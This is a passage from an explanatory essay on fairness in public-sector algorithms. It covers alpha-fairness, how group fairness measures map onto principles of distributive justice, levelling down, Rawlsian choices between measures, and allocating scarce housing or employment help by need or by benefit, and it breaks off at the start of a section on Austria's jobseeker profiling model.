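The choice changes from B to C when α reaches about 5.8. Replacing B with C gives Tom 1 and takes 8 from the others, so only a very strong priority for the worst-off would justify it.

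A finite α is still partly open to the objection against maximin. When α is above 1, the amount that any one person can add to the sum has an upper limit. At an α of 2, a policy that leaves Tom below 0.8 therefore ranks below policy C, however much the other four gain. At an α of 6, this floor rises to about 2.9. The Nash product has no such floor above zero, because logarithms can grow without limit.

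### Why data cannot supply alpha

The town can learn a great deal about the utilities from research. It might learn that strict screening harms Tom more than anyone thought, and this could change the best policy even if α stays the same. But two officials who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether α should be 2 or 6, and no further fact about the five residents would prove either of them wrong.

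A survey could measure which α people favour, and researchers have run experiments that place people behind an artificial veil of ignorance. The results describe the views of the people who took part. To base a policy on them, the town must also assume that it ought to follow public opinion, and decide whether Tom's answer counts for more than a non-claimant's. These are questions about who has a say rather than about distribution.

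Heidari and colleagues suggest that the number could also come from how much people dislike risk. They ask which model a cautious person would choose without knowing whose place they would take. This is sensible if the figures measure benefits such as salaries. But economists often calculate utilities from the risks people are willing to take. Arrow points out that such utilities already reflect dislike of risk, so applying it again would count it twice. It is also unclear why Tom's caution about his own life should determine how much others owe him.

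The town also can't copy its α from somewhere else. If every utility in the example were 2 higher, the choice would move from B to C at an α of about 8.7 instead of 5.8. An α of 7 would favour C on the original scale but B on the new one, so the number means little until the town has decided what counts as a utility of zero.

The town may not need to agree on an exact value of α. Officials can calculate the value at which the best policy changes and ask residents whether they would give the worst-off more or less priority than that. People who favour 0.5, 2 and 5 have quite different views of justice, but they would all choose B in this case.

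## What fairness measures imply for the worst-off

A town that has agreed how much priority to give the worst-off still can't tell its engineers which fairness measure to use. Social welfare functions rank policies by how well people fare, whereas group fairness measures compare how often an agency makes each kind of decision or error. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a way to translate between the two. They show that the common measures all follow from four choices:

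- how much utility a decision gives or costs the person it concerns;
- which groups to compare;
- which differences between people justify unequal claims to utility;
- which pattern of justice the result should follow, such as equality.

### Reading a measure as a principle of distribution

In the simplest version, a person's utility depends only on the decision and on whether the person has the predicted property, so it has four possible values. In fraud screening, these are the utilities of being investigated or not, for people with correct claims and for people with incorrect ones.

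Statistical parity is the same as equal average utility across groups if an investigation lowers every claimant's utility by 1, whether or not the claim is correct, and all claimants are equally entitled to be left alone. A group's average utility is then minus the fraction of its members that the agency investigates, so groups have equal utility when the agency investigates them at equal rates. If an investigation lowers utility by 5 instead of 1, parity holds in the same cases, but a 10-percentage-point gap in investigation rates produces a gap of 0.5 in average utility instead of 0.1.

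Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, usually concerns a benefit such as a loan. A lender using it assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan. The lender therefore compares average utility among those people and ignores what happens to everyone else, including borrowers who default and lose their homes. In fraud screening, being flagged is a disadvantage, so the counterpart is equal false positive rates, which compare only people whose claims are correct. Equalized odds requires separate comparisons among people who have the predicted property and among those who lack it.

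Amsterdam's measure, the false positive share, fits the same scheme. An investigation counts as a harm of 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not, and the measure averages this harm over everyone in the group.

Predictive parity compares people whom the agency has already flagged, so it makes the agency's own decision determine who has an equal claim. It is hard to see why a flag should give anyone a moral claim or take one away. Calibration raises the same difficulty because it compares people with the same score. Both measures make more sense as conditions on what a flag or score is evidence for, which is how Northpointe used predictive parity when it defended COMPAS.

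Even the fairness measures that translate well into utility do so only if a decision has the same effect on members of every group. If a wrongful investigation does twice as much harm to people in a group without savings as to people in other groups, equal utility requires that group's false positive rate to be half that of the others.

A group average also reveals little about any one member's chances. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, raise this objection to Sune Holm's attempt to base a class of parity measures on a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome. In the relevant cases, Broome's principle requires equal chances for individuals, which the parity measures don't provide. If an agency wrongly investigates a tenth of the correct claims in both groups every year, each honest claimant may face a 10 percent risk, or the same tenth of families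 may be wrongly investigated every year.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose a more modest role for the measures. In their view, a principle of justice sets the goal, every real system falls short of it to some extent, and fairness concerns how those shortfalls are distributed across groups.

### Patterns other than equality

All the standard measures use equality as their pattern. Baumann and colleagues keep the other three choices and replace that one. Suppose an agency can choose between three policies, with these invented average utilities for two groups of equal size:

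| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Policy 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

| Pattern | Requirement | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Both groups have the same average utility | 3 |
| Maximin | The worse-off group does as well as possible | 2 |
| Priority | The largest k × (worse-off group) + (better-off group), with k above 1 | 1 if k is below 3, 2 if it is above 3 |
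| Minimum level | Every group reaches a threshold t | Any of them if t is 4, only 2 if t is 5, none if t is 6 |

Only the first pattern selects policy 3, which is worse than policy 2 for both groups. The minimum level is attractive for benefits, where the law often already defines a minimum income, but it doesn't help choose between policies that all meet it or all fall short of it.

### Accuracy under a parity constraint

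Engineers usually maximise accuracy among the models that satisfy a parity constraint, rather than maximising equality itself. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether someone behind a veil of ignorance could ever want such a rule. Their imagined chooser first learns her group and then everything else about herself, and her aversion to the first risk can be as strong as she likes. So the welfare function takes each group's average utility, applies a function that rises at a constant or decreasing rate, and averages the results.

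The paper's example has two groups of equal size. Eighty percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 need a treatment. The clinic can see only which group a patient belongs to. A patient gets a utility of 1 from the right decision and 0 from the wrong one.

| Rule | Group 1 | Group 0 | Average | Equalized odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only group 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Treat everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
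| Treat nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Treat half of each group at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Because the clinic can't tell who within a group needs treatment, it can satisfy equalized odds only by treating the same fraction q of both groups. Group 1 then gets 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) and group 0 gets 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q). These add up to 1 for any q, so the average is always 0.5.

Relaxing the constraint doesn't help, because the best rule for welfare treats every needy patient in group 1 and none in group 0, which violates equalized odds as much as possible. Giving more weight to the worse-off group doesn't help either. Treating everyone is as good as giving both groups 0.5 on a utilitarian view, 0.45 if the welfare function uses square roots, and 0.2 under maximin. Treating only group 1 is as good as giving both groups 0.8 under all three.

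Liang and Lu prove that the conflict is general. For any measure of accuracy combined with statistical parity, equalized odds, or equal rates of one kind of error, and any welfare function of their type, there is some population for which the two lead to different choices. The theorem doesn't establish how common such populations are. If 80 percent of both groups needed the treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and also satisfy equalized odds.

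The theorem also covers only decisions that are good for some people and bad for others. Almost every claimant would rather avoid an investigation, so the theorem does not cover fraud screening if utility means the claimant's own interest. Liang and Lu conclude only that parity constraints need a separate justification, because the veil of ignorance does not provide one.

Comparing patients within each group partly justifies the random rule, which decides treatment by coin toss. Under the rule that treats only group 1, a sick member of group 0 has no chance of treatment, and a healthy member of group 1 is certain to get a treatment she doesn't need. Under the random rule, all four kinds of patient (sick and healthy, in either group) have an even chance of the right decision, and no other rule gives the worst-placed kind as high a chance. Maximin therefore favours the random rule when applied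 to the four kinds of patient, but it favours treating only group 1 when applied to the two groups. Applying the principle requires first deciding who counts as "the worst-off".

### Levelling down

If the clinic adopts the random rule, both groups' welfare falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off and nobody better off, and they use it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The clinic's case is unusual because the groups were already equally well off, so the only gain is equal error rates.

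Baumann and colleagues give an example in which parity also changes health inequality. A new drug cures a cancer but has severe side effects for some patients. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and one without them loses nothing. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above one half. Minority patients have side effects more often because the clinical trials were unrepresentative.

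Suppose, as an invented example, that the majority and minority groups have ten patients each. Eight majority patients and four minority patients have an 80 percent chance of avoiding side effects, and the others have a 40 percent chance.

| | Minority treated | Minority average loss | Majority treated | Majority average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to benefit | 4 of 10 | 0.304 | 8 of 10 | 0.208 |
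| Statistical parity | 6 of 10 | 0.320 | 6 of 10 | 0.256 |

Under parity, the hospital gives the drug to two minority patients it will probably harm and withholds it from two majority patients it would probably help. The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.096 to 0.064, but both groups are worse off. Maximin would keep the original policy.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, show that something similar can happen during ordinary training. They measure a group's welfare by the fraction of its members who get a favourable decision. They trained a standard classifier under a limit on how closely its scores may vary with group membership, and traced the effects of tightening that limit. Sometimes the model fit its data worse without any change in its decisions. At other points, one person's decision changed from favourable to unfavourable and nobody gained. So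 a decision maker who always prefers the "fairer" of two models violates the Pareto principle, because that model is sometimes worse for someone and better for no one.

Hu and Chen found such cases in the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records often used for testing. As the constraint tightened, the fractions of women and men who received favourable decisions went up and down. One limitation is that the constraint is an easily computed stand-in for parity, so tightening it doesn't guarantee more equal decisions. Hu and Chen reply that many other stand-ins behave in the same way. A second limitation is that they count every favourable decision as a gain, even a loan that will ruin the borrower.

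Hu and Chen also work backwards from a set of decisions to the priorities that would justify it. If an agency's decisions maximise a weighted sum of utilities, each person's weight must be inversely proportional to what they stood to gain at the margin. Suppose an agency is equally willing to give the last place on a debt programme to someone who would gain 2 or to someone who would gain 8. It is then giving the first person four times the weight of the second. That may be right if the first person is much poorer, but most agencies have never worked out such a number.

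The most practical egalitarian reply to the levelling-down objection is that an agency should first try to improve its data. If Liang and Lu's clinic had a reliable test for who needs treatment, both groups would get 1 and equalized odds would hold. Baumann and colleagues accept this reply but warn that better data won't remove inequalities that exist in society, so a choice between equality and welfare may remain.

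Another proposal is to combine equality with a baseline, so that no group is worse off than it would be without any fairness rule. This prevents levelling down but has a serious drawback for egalitarians. An agency with a fixed number of investigations to carry out can investigate one group less only by investigating the other more, and the baseline forbids that however privileged the other group is.

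Another reply is that equality is one value among several. Someone can think the smaller health gap in the cancer example is good in one respect and still oppose the policy because the harm to patients matters more. I find no flaw in this reply, but it treats parity as something to weigh, as Kinney's weighted sum does, rather than as a fixed constraint.

The last reply is that a sick member of group 0 whom the clinic turns away because of her group may feel that it does not regard her as an equal, and the table of utilities leaves this out. If this insult is serious enough, dropping the group-based rule makes some people better off, so the case is no longer one of levelling down.

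### When alpha-fairness leads to parity

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, start from the welfare function and ask which parity measures its best policy happens to satisfy. An agency must select a fixed number of people for a benefit. A person has a utility of b without it and a + b with it. Under alpha-fairness, selecting that person adds

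**((a + b)^(1 − α) − b^(1 − α)) / (1 − α), or ln(a + b) − ln b if α = 1**

to social welfare, and the best policy selects the people for whom this number is largest. Suppose the last place can go to a candidate who has 4 and would gain 2, or to one who has 1 and would gain 1. The utilitarian rule selects the first. The second takes over once α exceeds about 0.57.

Chen and colleagues then assume that everyone in the protected group has the same starting utility, which is lower than everyone else's. Gains from selection are spread evenly over ranges that differ across three scenarios.

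| Scenario | Gains, protected group | Gains, everyone else | When the best policy gives statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job interviews that protected candidates are less likely to turn into jobs | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | At an α of 0.83, if the agency selects 60 percent of all candidates |
| 2. University places that help some poor students more than anyone else | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | At a lower α than in scenario 1 |
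| 3. Mortgages that some borrowers can't repay | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Never, if the agency selects more than two-thirds |

In the first two scenarios, an α below 1 is usually enough to reach parity. When α is 1, which gives the Nash product, the best policy typically selects a larger fraction of the protected group than of everyone else. So parity can select fewer people from the protected group than a moderate priority for the worse-off would require. Scenario 2 needs a lower α than scenario 1 because the utilitarian rule already counts the large gains of poor students. In scenario 3, selection harms a third of the protected group, and no value of α can justify harming them to equalize selection rates.

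These thresholds come from invented utilities and would change if the zero point changed. A more robust lesson is that the same measure can require too little of an agency in one setting and cause harm in another.

For the other two measures, Chen and colleagues assume that 50 percent of the protected group and 65 percent of everyone else are qualified. With 60 percent qualified overall, the protected group must be a third of the population. They also assume the agency selects qualified people before unqualified ones within each group. They use the term "equalized odds" for a weaker measure, equal opportunity. The table shows the selection rates that satisfy each measure under these assumptions, with the protected group first.

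| Selected overall | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% and 25% | 21% and 27% | Any split with at most 50% of the protected group |
| 60% | 60% and 60% | 50% and 65% | 50% and 65% |
| 80% | 80% and 80% | Any split with at least 50% of the protected group | 67% and 87% |

When places are scarce, equal opportunity allows a lower selection rate for the protected group than statistical parity does, so a smaller α is generally enough to achieve equal opportunity. When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, equal opportunity requires the agency to select every qualified person and nobody else, which amounts to perfect accuracy.

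Predictive parity is the weakest of the measures. When places are scarce, everyone selected is qualified, so an agency satisfies the measure almost automatically. It constrains the agency only when the agency selects more people than are qualified, which few agencies want to do. Chen and colleagues mention parole as a possible exception. If released prisoners from one group reoffend less often, the board may have held that group to a stricter standard.

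The verdict depends heavily on the assumption that agencies can put qualified people first, which real agencies often can't do. In the benefits example at the start, about 70 percent of the people flagged had correct claims, although the agency flagged only a small part of the population. When errors are this common, predictive parity is far from guaranteed, and a difference between groups can mean that a flag is weaker evidence against one of them.

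### Minimax group fairness

Some researchers apply maximin to errors instead of utilities. Minimax group fairness selects the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. *MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) presents it as a Rawlsian solution to algorithmic bias. The invented figures below are for two groups of equal size.

| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Overall | Selected by |
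|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5% | 27% | 16% | Maximum accuracy |
| Model Y | 12% | 22% | 17% | Minimax |
| Model Z | 25% | 25% | 25% | Equal error rates |

Minimax avoids model Z, which is worse than model Y for both groups, so it is safe from the crudest kind of levelling down. But helping the worst-served group differs from helping the worst-off person. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, writes the goal as

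**minimise, over all models, the largest value of (1/|G|) × Σ loss(i), summed over the members i of group G**

and points out that this is Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Suppose model X makes 27 errors per 100 members of group B, all of them about people with savings, and model Y makes 22, all of them about people who can't pay next month's rent. Minimax selects model Y, although the poorest members of the group would be far better off with model X.

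The group with the most errors may not be the poorest either. If group A consists of single parents on benefits and group B of business owners with irregular incomes, moving from model X to model Y more than doubles the errors about the single parents. Amsterdam's check of caseworkers found that they made more errors about Dutch nationals than about others, but few people would conclude that Dutch nationals were the city's worst-off applicants.

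Applying minimax to individuals avoids having to choose groups, but if every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, all models that make at least one mistake have the same worst case. Minimax then ranks them equally, however many mistakes each one makes. If losses vary in size, the person whose outcome is hardest to predict may determine which model is chosen.

Rigobon proposes a compromise between the average loss and the largest individual loss, (1/λ) × ln(average of e^(λ × loss)). It approaches the average loss as λ shrinks to zero and the largest individual loss as λ grows. In tests on several real datasets, more complex models could reduce both the average loss and the worst loss at once. But making the groups' average losses more equal could conflict sharply with reducing the worst individual loss.

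Heidari and colleagues trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping welfare above a set level. They calculated welfare from individual benefits, without using group labels. As they raised the level, accuracy fell, but the differences in false positive and false negative rates between groups consistently shrank. The effect on statistical parity was mixed. Concern for individuals who do badly can therefore narrow gaps between groups, though it isn't guaranteed to.

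### Choosing a measure with Rawls's principles

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, uses Rawls's theory to choose between fairness measures. For access to education and jobs, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity takes precedence, and Buijsman thinks it favours statistical parity, possibly among people with similar qualifications. For most other decisions he relies on the difference principle. Under that principle, an agency should find out which kind of error most affects the welfare of the worst-off and focus on the measure that tracks that error. It should accept a loss of accuracy only if the worst-off end up better off in absolute terms.

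Buijsman's main case is lending. In a study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, correcting a biased mortgage model cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.46 percentage points. The number of black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. Their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820, but total lending to them still grew from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. This is a success by the usual standards, but the overall false positive rate rose by 362 percent, and Buijsman suspects that many of the new borrowers took on debts they couldn't afford.

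Simulations by Liu and colleagues in 2018 make the worry plausible. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) summarises them as showing that a fairness constraint meant to help a protected group does not guarantee that the group is better off in the long run. Whether black applicants lost out in the mortgage study depends on what counted as a false positive. If false positives were borrowers who defaulted, Buijsman is probably right. If they were only people whom lenders had turned down in the past, many of them may have been people who would have repaid.

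In medical diagnosis, he expects false negatives to matter more, so he would compare their rates. A missed cancer usually harms a patient more than a false alarm, provided that doctors run further tests before they start treatment. The worst-off patients could be the sickest or the poorest, and he chooses the poorest because Rawls's principle concerns people's position in society as a whole.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "this error matters most" to "equalise this error". The difference principle favours whatever gives the worst-off the highest welfare, and equal error rates may not do that. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly investigates 6 percent of its poorest honest claimants and 3 percent of the others. It could equalise the rates by wrongly investigating 6 percent of everyone, but the poorest would gain nothing. A consistent Rawlsian would try to lower the 6 percent rate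 and would change the 3 percent rate only if that helped the poorest. Buijsman's own rule for trade-offs implies the same, so the measure is more useful for finding possible problems than as a target.

He also admits that agencies rarely know how well off the worst-off are, let alone how a model will affect them over many years. He answers that the principle at least determines what agencies should try to estimate.

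The earlier doubt about using Rawls's theory outside society's basic structure applies to single algorithms too. A Prindle Institute commentary (2026) lists that structure as the constitution, the courts, property, the economy and the family. Buijsman replies that a society can't satisfy Rawls's principles if only its government follows them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms apply to AI in certain settings and require particular attention to its effects on the worst-off.

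### Maximin one decision at a time

Even if Rawls's theory applies to single algorithms, there is a mathematical reason for caution. Suppose a housing agency and a benefits agency must each choose between two rules, and their decisions affect two residents, Ines and Karl.

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, unequal rule | 2 | 6 |
| Housing, equal rule | 3 | 3 |
| Benefits, unequal rule | 6 | 2 |
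| Benefits, equal rule | 3 | 3 |

Both agencies apply maximin and choose the equal rule, because its lowest utility is 3, compared with 2 under the unequal rule. If utilities add up across decisions, Ines and Karl end up with 6 each, but they would have had 8 each if both agencies had chosen the unequal rule. Applying maximin to each decision separately has left the worst-off person worse off than necessary. The utilitarian rule avoids this problem when utilities add up and neither agency's choice limits the other's, because choosing the largest total in each decision then gives the largest total overall.

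Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, showed that, under two leading theories of fairness, distributions can each be fair on their own but unfair when combined. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, brought this problem from moral philosophy into the debate about algorithms.

The example works because Ines loses at one office and gains at the other. If she lost at both, the unequal rules would leave her with 4 and Karl with 12, and applying maximin at each office would protect her. Many of the people in this history are in that position. The Dutch families who lost their childcare benefit often had low incomes already, and nothing suggests that other agencies compensated them.

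Luck can also even out over many decisions if the outcomes are independent. For example, suppose there are 20 decisions, each between a rule that gives everyone 2 and a rule that gives each person 1 or 5 with equal chance. Maximin selects the first rule every time, and everyone ends up with 40. Under the second rule, the average total is 60, and only about 0.6 percent of people finish below 40. A strict follower of maximin would still object on behalf of that 0.6 percent. The stronger objection is that agencies share data, so a person whose false record follows her from office to office may get 1 all 20 times.

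An agency that wants to help the worst-off therefore has to consider what is happening to the people it decides about beyond what its own files record. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might reduce inequality more than applying Rawls's principle to individual algorithms. That is probably true of inequality overall, but an official setting an algorithm's threshold cannot enact such policies and still has to decide where to set it.

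### The assumptions behind each measure

The table lists the principle closest to each fairness measure and what an agency must assume to rely on that measure.

| Measure | Implied principle | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal average utility for whole groups | The decision does everyone the same good or the same harm |
| Equal opportunity | Equal average utility among people who merit the benefit | The effects on everyone else don't matter |
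| Equal false positive rates | Equal average utility among people wrongly at risk of a flag | A wrongful flag does equal harm in every group |
| Equalized odds | Equal average utility among people with the same true status | True status is the only thing that justifies unequal treatment, and the records show it correctly |
| False positive share | An equal burden of wrongful flags on whole groups | Justified investigations do no harm that counts, and honest members of a group with a high base rate may run a higher risk |
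| Predictive parity | Equal average utility among people the agency has selected | Selection itself gives people equal claims |
| Calibration | The same, among people with equal scores | An equal score gives people equal claims |
| Minimax group error | Maximin between groups, the utilitarian rule within them | The group with the most errors is the worst-off |
| Welfare of the worst-off group | Maximin between groups | The agency can measure welfare and can judge its decision apart from everyone else's |

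## Allocating scarce public help by predicted need

An agency that wants to help the worst-off first often cannot help all of them, because there are more homeless people than flats and more jobseekers than training places. Many homelessness services in North America therefore rank clients by a vulnerability score, which may be a model's estimate of a person's risk of becoming chronically homeless. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes similar rankings in emergency care, child welfare and schools.

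The agency must first decide what its ranking should reflect. Suppose a city has one available flat and three applicants. The table shows each applicant's chance of being homeless a year from now, using invented numbers.

| | Without the flat | With the flat | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Cleo | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

If the agency allocates by greatest need, Ada gets the flat, as she would under leximin. If it allocates by greatest expected benefit, Ben gets it. A lottery would give all three an equal chance. A prioritarian would choose Ada over Ben only if they gave a reduction in her risk more than 2.5 times the weight of the same reduction in his. With 100 flats and 100 such trios of applicants, choosing by benefit would prevent 50 cases of homelessness, a lottery about 28, and choosing by need 20.

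### Do the neediest people benefit most?

Statisticians write Y(0) for a person's outcome without help and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Need is the expected value of Y(0), given what the agency knows about the person, and benefit is the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0). An agency can estimate need from old records of people who got no help. Benefit is harder to estimate because the agency can't observe the same person both with and without help. It has to compare similar people who did and did not get help, preferably in a randomised trial. If caseworkers chose whom to help, the comparison can be misleading because they may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

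In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested the two targets on data from five randomised trials. The trials covered large grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most trials, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

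Choosing by benefit did much better than choosing by need when the researchers simulated very good data by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. It often still did better when they deliberately biased the estimates by removing treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly. It also usually did better when they gave extra weight to the gains of high-risk people or judged the results by the Nash product. So caring more about the worst-off does not automatically justify ranking people by need, because a programme may not help some high-risk people.

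The same trials also show why agencies rank by need anyway. In most of the trials, the available data were too poor to predict who would benefit. The results show how much accurate estimates of benefit would be worth to an agency, but few agencies could produce them today.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that ranking by need can fit common ideas about who deserves help. It also gives a reason to prioritize the people who would benefit most. In unemployment services, for example, this could free up staff time because those people would find work sooner, and some of that time could then go to people in greater need.

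### Strict ranking and weighted shares

An agency that has sorted people into categories of need can allocate places in at least two ways. Under strict ranking, it serves everyone in the most urgent category, then everyone in the next, until the places run out. Moon and Guha assume that it draws lots within the category where places run out. Under weighted shares, it gives each category a fixed fraction of the places.

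Let B be the number of places, nᵢ the number of people in category i, and Hᵢ the number of people in more urgent categories. Moon and Guha's formula for a person's chance of a place under strict ranking can be written as

**Pᵢ = (B − Hᵢ) / nᵢ, but never below 0 or above 1**

Under weighted shares, with a weight of wᵢ for category i and a total weight of W, it is

**Pᵢ = (wᵢ / W) × B / nᵢ, but never above 1**

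Suppose 100 people need housing, and they belong to two social groups.

| Category | Everyone | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Urgent | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Less urgent | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 |

With 30 places, strict ranking houses all 20 people in the first category and gives each of the 40 people in the second a 25 percent chance. On average, group X can expect 12.5 places for its 30 members, 10 from the first category and 2.5 from the second. Group Y can expect 17.5 places for its 70 members, 10 from the first category and 7.5 from the second. The next table compares these results with those for 10 places, for weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and for a lottery among all 100 people.

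| Rule and places | Group X housed | Group Y housed | Gap in points | Ratio | Most urgent people housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 30 | 41.7% | 25.0% | 16.7 | 1.7 | 20 of 20 |
| Strict ranking, 10 | 16.7% | 7.1% | 9.5 | 2.3 | 10 of 20 |
| Weighted shares, 30 | 37.5% | 26.8% | 10.7 | 1.4 | 15 of 20 |
| Weighted shares, 10 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5 of 20 |
| Lottery, 30 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 1 | 6 of 20 on average |
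| Lottery, 10 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 of 20 on average |

When the city cuts the places from 30 to 10 under strict ranking, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio grows. Moon and Guha think the ratio is closer to what applicants experience. Under weighted shares the ratio stays at 1.4, because a cut reduces every category's places by the same proportion.

They illustrate this with shelter data from Toronto. If the city housed 5 percent of the shelter population and put families strictly before single adults, 5.5 percent of refugee claimants and 4.4 percent of other people would get housing, since claimants more often come as families. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes claimants' chances 26 percent higher. Giving families 70 percent of the places and single adults 30 percent would reduce this relative advantage to 13 percent. The researchers chose these weights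 arbitrarily, so the example shows how the two rules work, not how Toronto allocates housing.

Ratios can also exaggerate small changes. If one group's chance is 40 percent and another's is 1 percent, adding one point to both cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20, though hardly anyone's prospects have changed. Moon and Guha also write that strict ranking can make the relative gap arbitrarily large as places become scarce, but this requires one group to be almost absent from the most urgent category. In the example of groups X and Y, the ratio can't rise above 2.3, because a third of X and a seventh of Y are in that category, and further cuts in places reduce both groups' chances in proportion.

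A larger problem with judging the rules by this ratio is that neither rule treats the two groups differently within a category. Group X does better because more of its members are in urgent need. If the categories are accurate, the city can make the groups' chances more equal only by housing fewer of the people in most urgent need. With 30 places, the weighted rule leaves 5 of the most urgent people homeless and houses 6 from the least urgent category. The weighted rule is easier to defend if the categories are unreliable, for example because members of group Y are reluctant to tell an interviewer about illness or violence.

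The two rules also give different results when need rises suddenly. If four more people entered the most urgent category when there were 30 places, strict ranking would house all four and cut the chances of people in the second category from 25 to 15 percent. Weighted shares would leave the second category's chances unchanged and cut those of the most urgent people from 75 to 62.5 percent. A city with fixed shares would have to adjust them often so that a bad winter didn't reduce only the chances of the people in most danger.

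Someone also has to decide who counts as needy. Moon and Guha cite the ethnographer Joanne Passaro, who argued that North American housing services put single men last because of common beliefs about which homeless people deserve help. If a strict ranking follows such beliefs and families fill every place, single men have no chance of getting one.

### A better model or more capacity?

A city whose model ranks people's need poorly could spend money on a better model or on more caseworkers. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) offers a way to compare the two. In the paper, an agency tries to find the worst-off part of the population, such as the 15 percent who will be unemployed longest. It can interview only some people, so it starts with those whose predicted outcomes are worst. Its success is measured by the fraction of the worst-off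 it reaches.

The researchers then calculate the prediction-access ratio:

**(increase in the fraction reached by interviewing more people) / (increase in the fraction reached by improving the model)**

The agency should expand its capacity if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of improving the model, is below this ratio. Suppose more interviews would reach another 18 percent of the worst-off, and a better model would reach another 9 percent. The ratio is 2, so the agency should pay for more interviews if they cost less than twice as much as the better model.

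To find out when the ratio is high, they assume that outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions. They describe the quality of the model by R², the fraction of the variation in outcomes that it explains. They then compare a small increase in R² with an equally small increase in the fraction of people interviewed. More capacity helps at least as much if three conditions hold:

- R² is between 0.15 and 0.85.
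- The worst-off group makes up between 3 and 50 percent of the population.
- The agency cannot interview more people than there are in that group.

Better predictions matter most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency has just enough capacity for everyone in need, which is why the researchers call prediction "a first and last-mile effort." When capacity is very small, the ratio can become very large, because even an excellent model doesn't help people whom the agency has no time to interview.

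They tested this on administrative records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long newly registered people would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15, which is typical of such predictions. About 15 percent of the unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Interviewing the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would reach 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and interviewing the top quarter would reach 56 percent. To reach 75 percent, the employment service would have to interview about 40 percent of all jobseekers, and more than 70 percent of those interviews would be with people who found work within a year.

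A four-level decision tree, short enough to print on one sheet of paper, did almost as well as the complex model. It reached between 1 and 8 percent fewer of the worst-off. A caseworker could explain it to a jobseeker, and the service could make up the difference with some extra interviews.

These results assume that an unnecessary interview does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of help but not for a fraud investigation. They also count people as reached once the agency has identified them. If there are only ten flats, doubling the number of interviews will find more people who need a flat but won't increase the number who get one.

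Another option is to give aid to everyone in the worst-off areas, which *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares with selecting individuals. Suppose a city has €100,000 for grants of €1,000, and 90 percent of households in its poorest neighbourhood are poor. Grants to 100 random households there would reach about 90 poor ones. If checking households individually cost €20,000, the city could afford only 80 grants, so it would reach fewer poor households even if every check were correct.

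Jacobsen and Kohli find that selecting areas works better when budgets are small, data are expensive, inequality between areas is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. Selecting areas also protects privacy, since neighbours can tell that a household is poor if it receives a poverty grant. But a poor family in a rich neighbourhood gets nothing. Their model maximises total gain, so it doesn't settle how much that family's exclusion should matter.

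### Austria's jobseeker model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to give its main support to the middle of three groups of jobseekers. Its system sorted people into these groups using their work histories and characteristics such as age, gender, citizenship and health. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the system from official documents.

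| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
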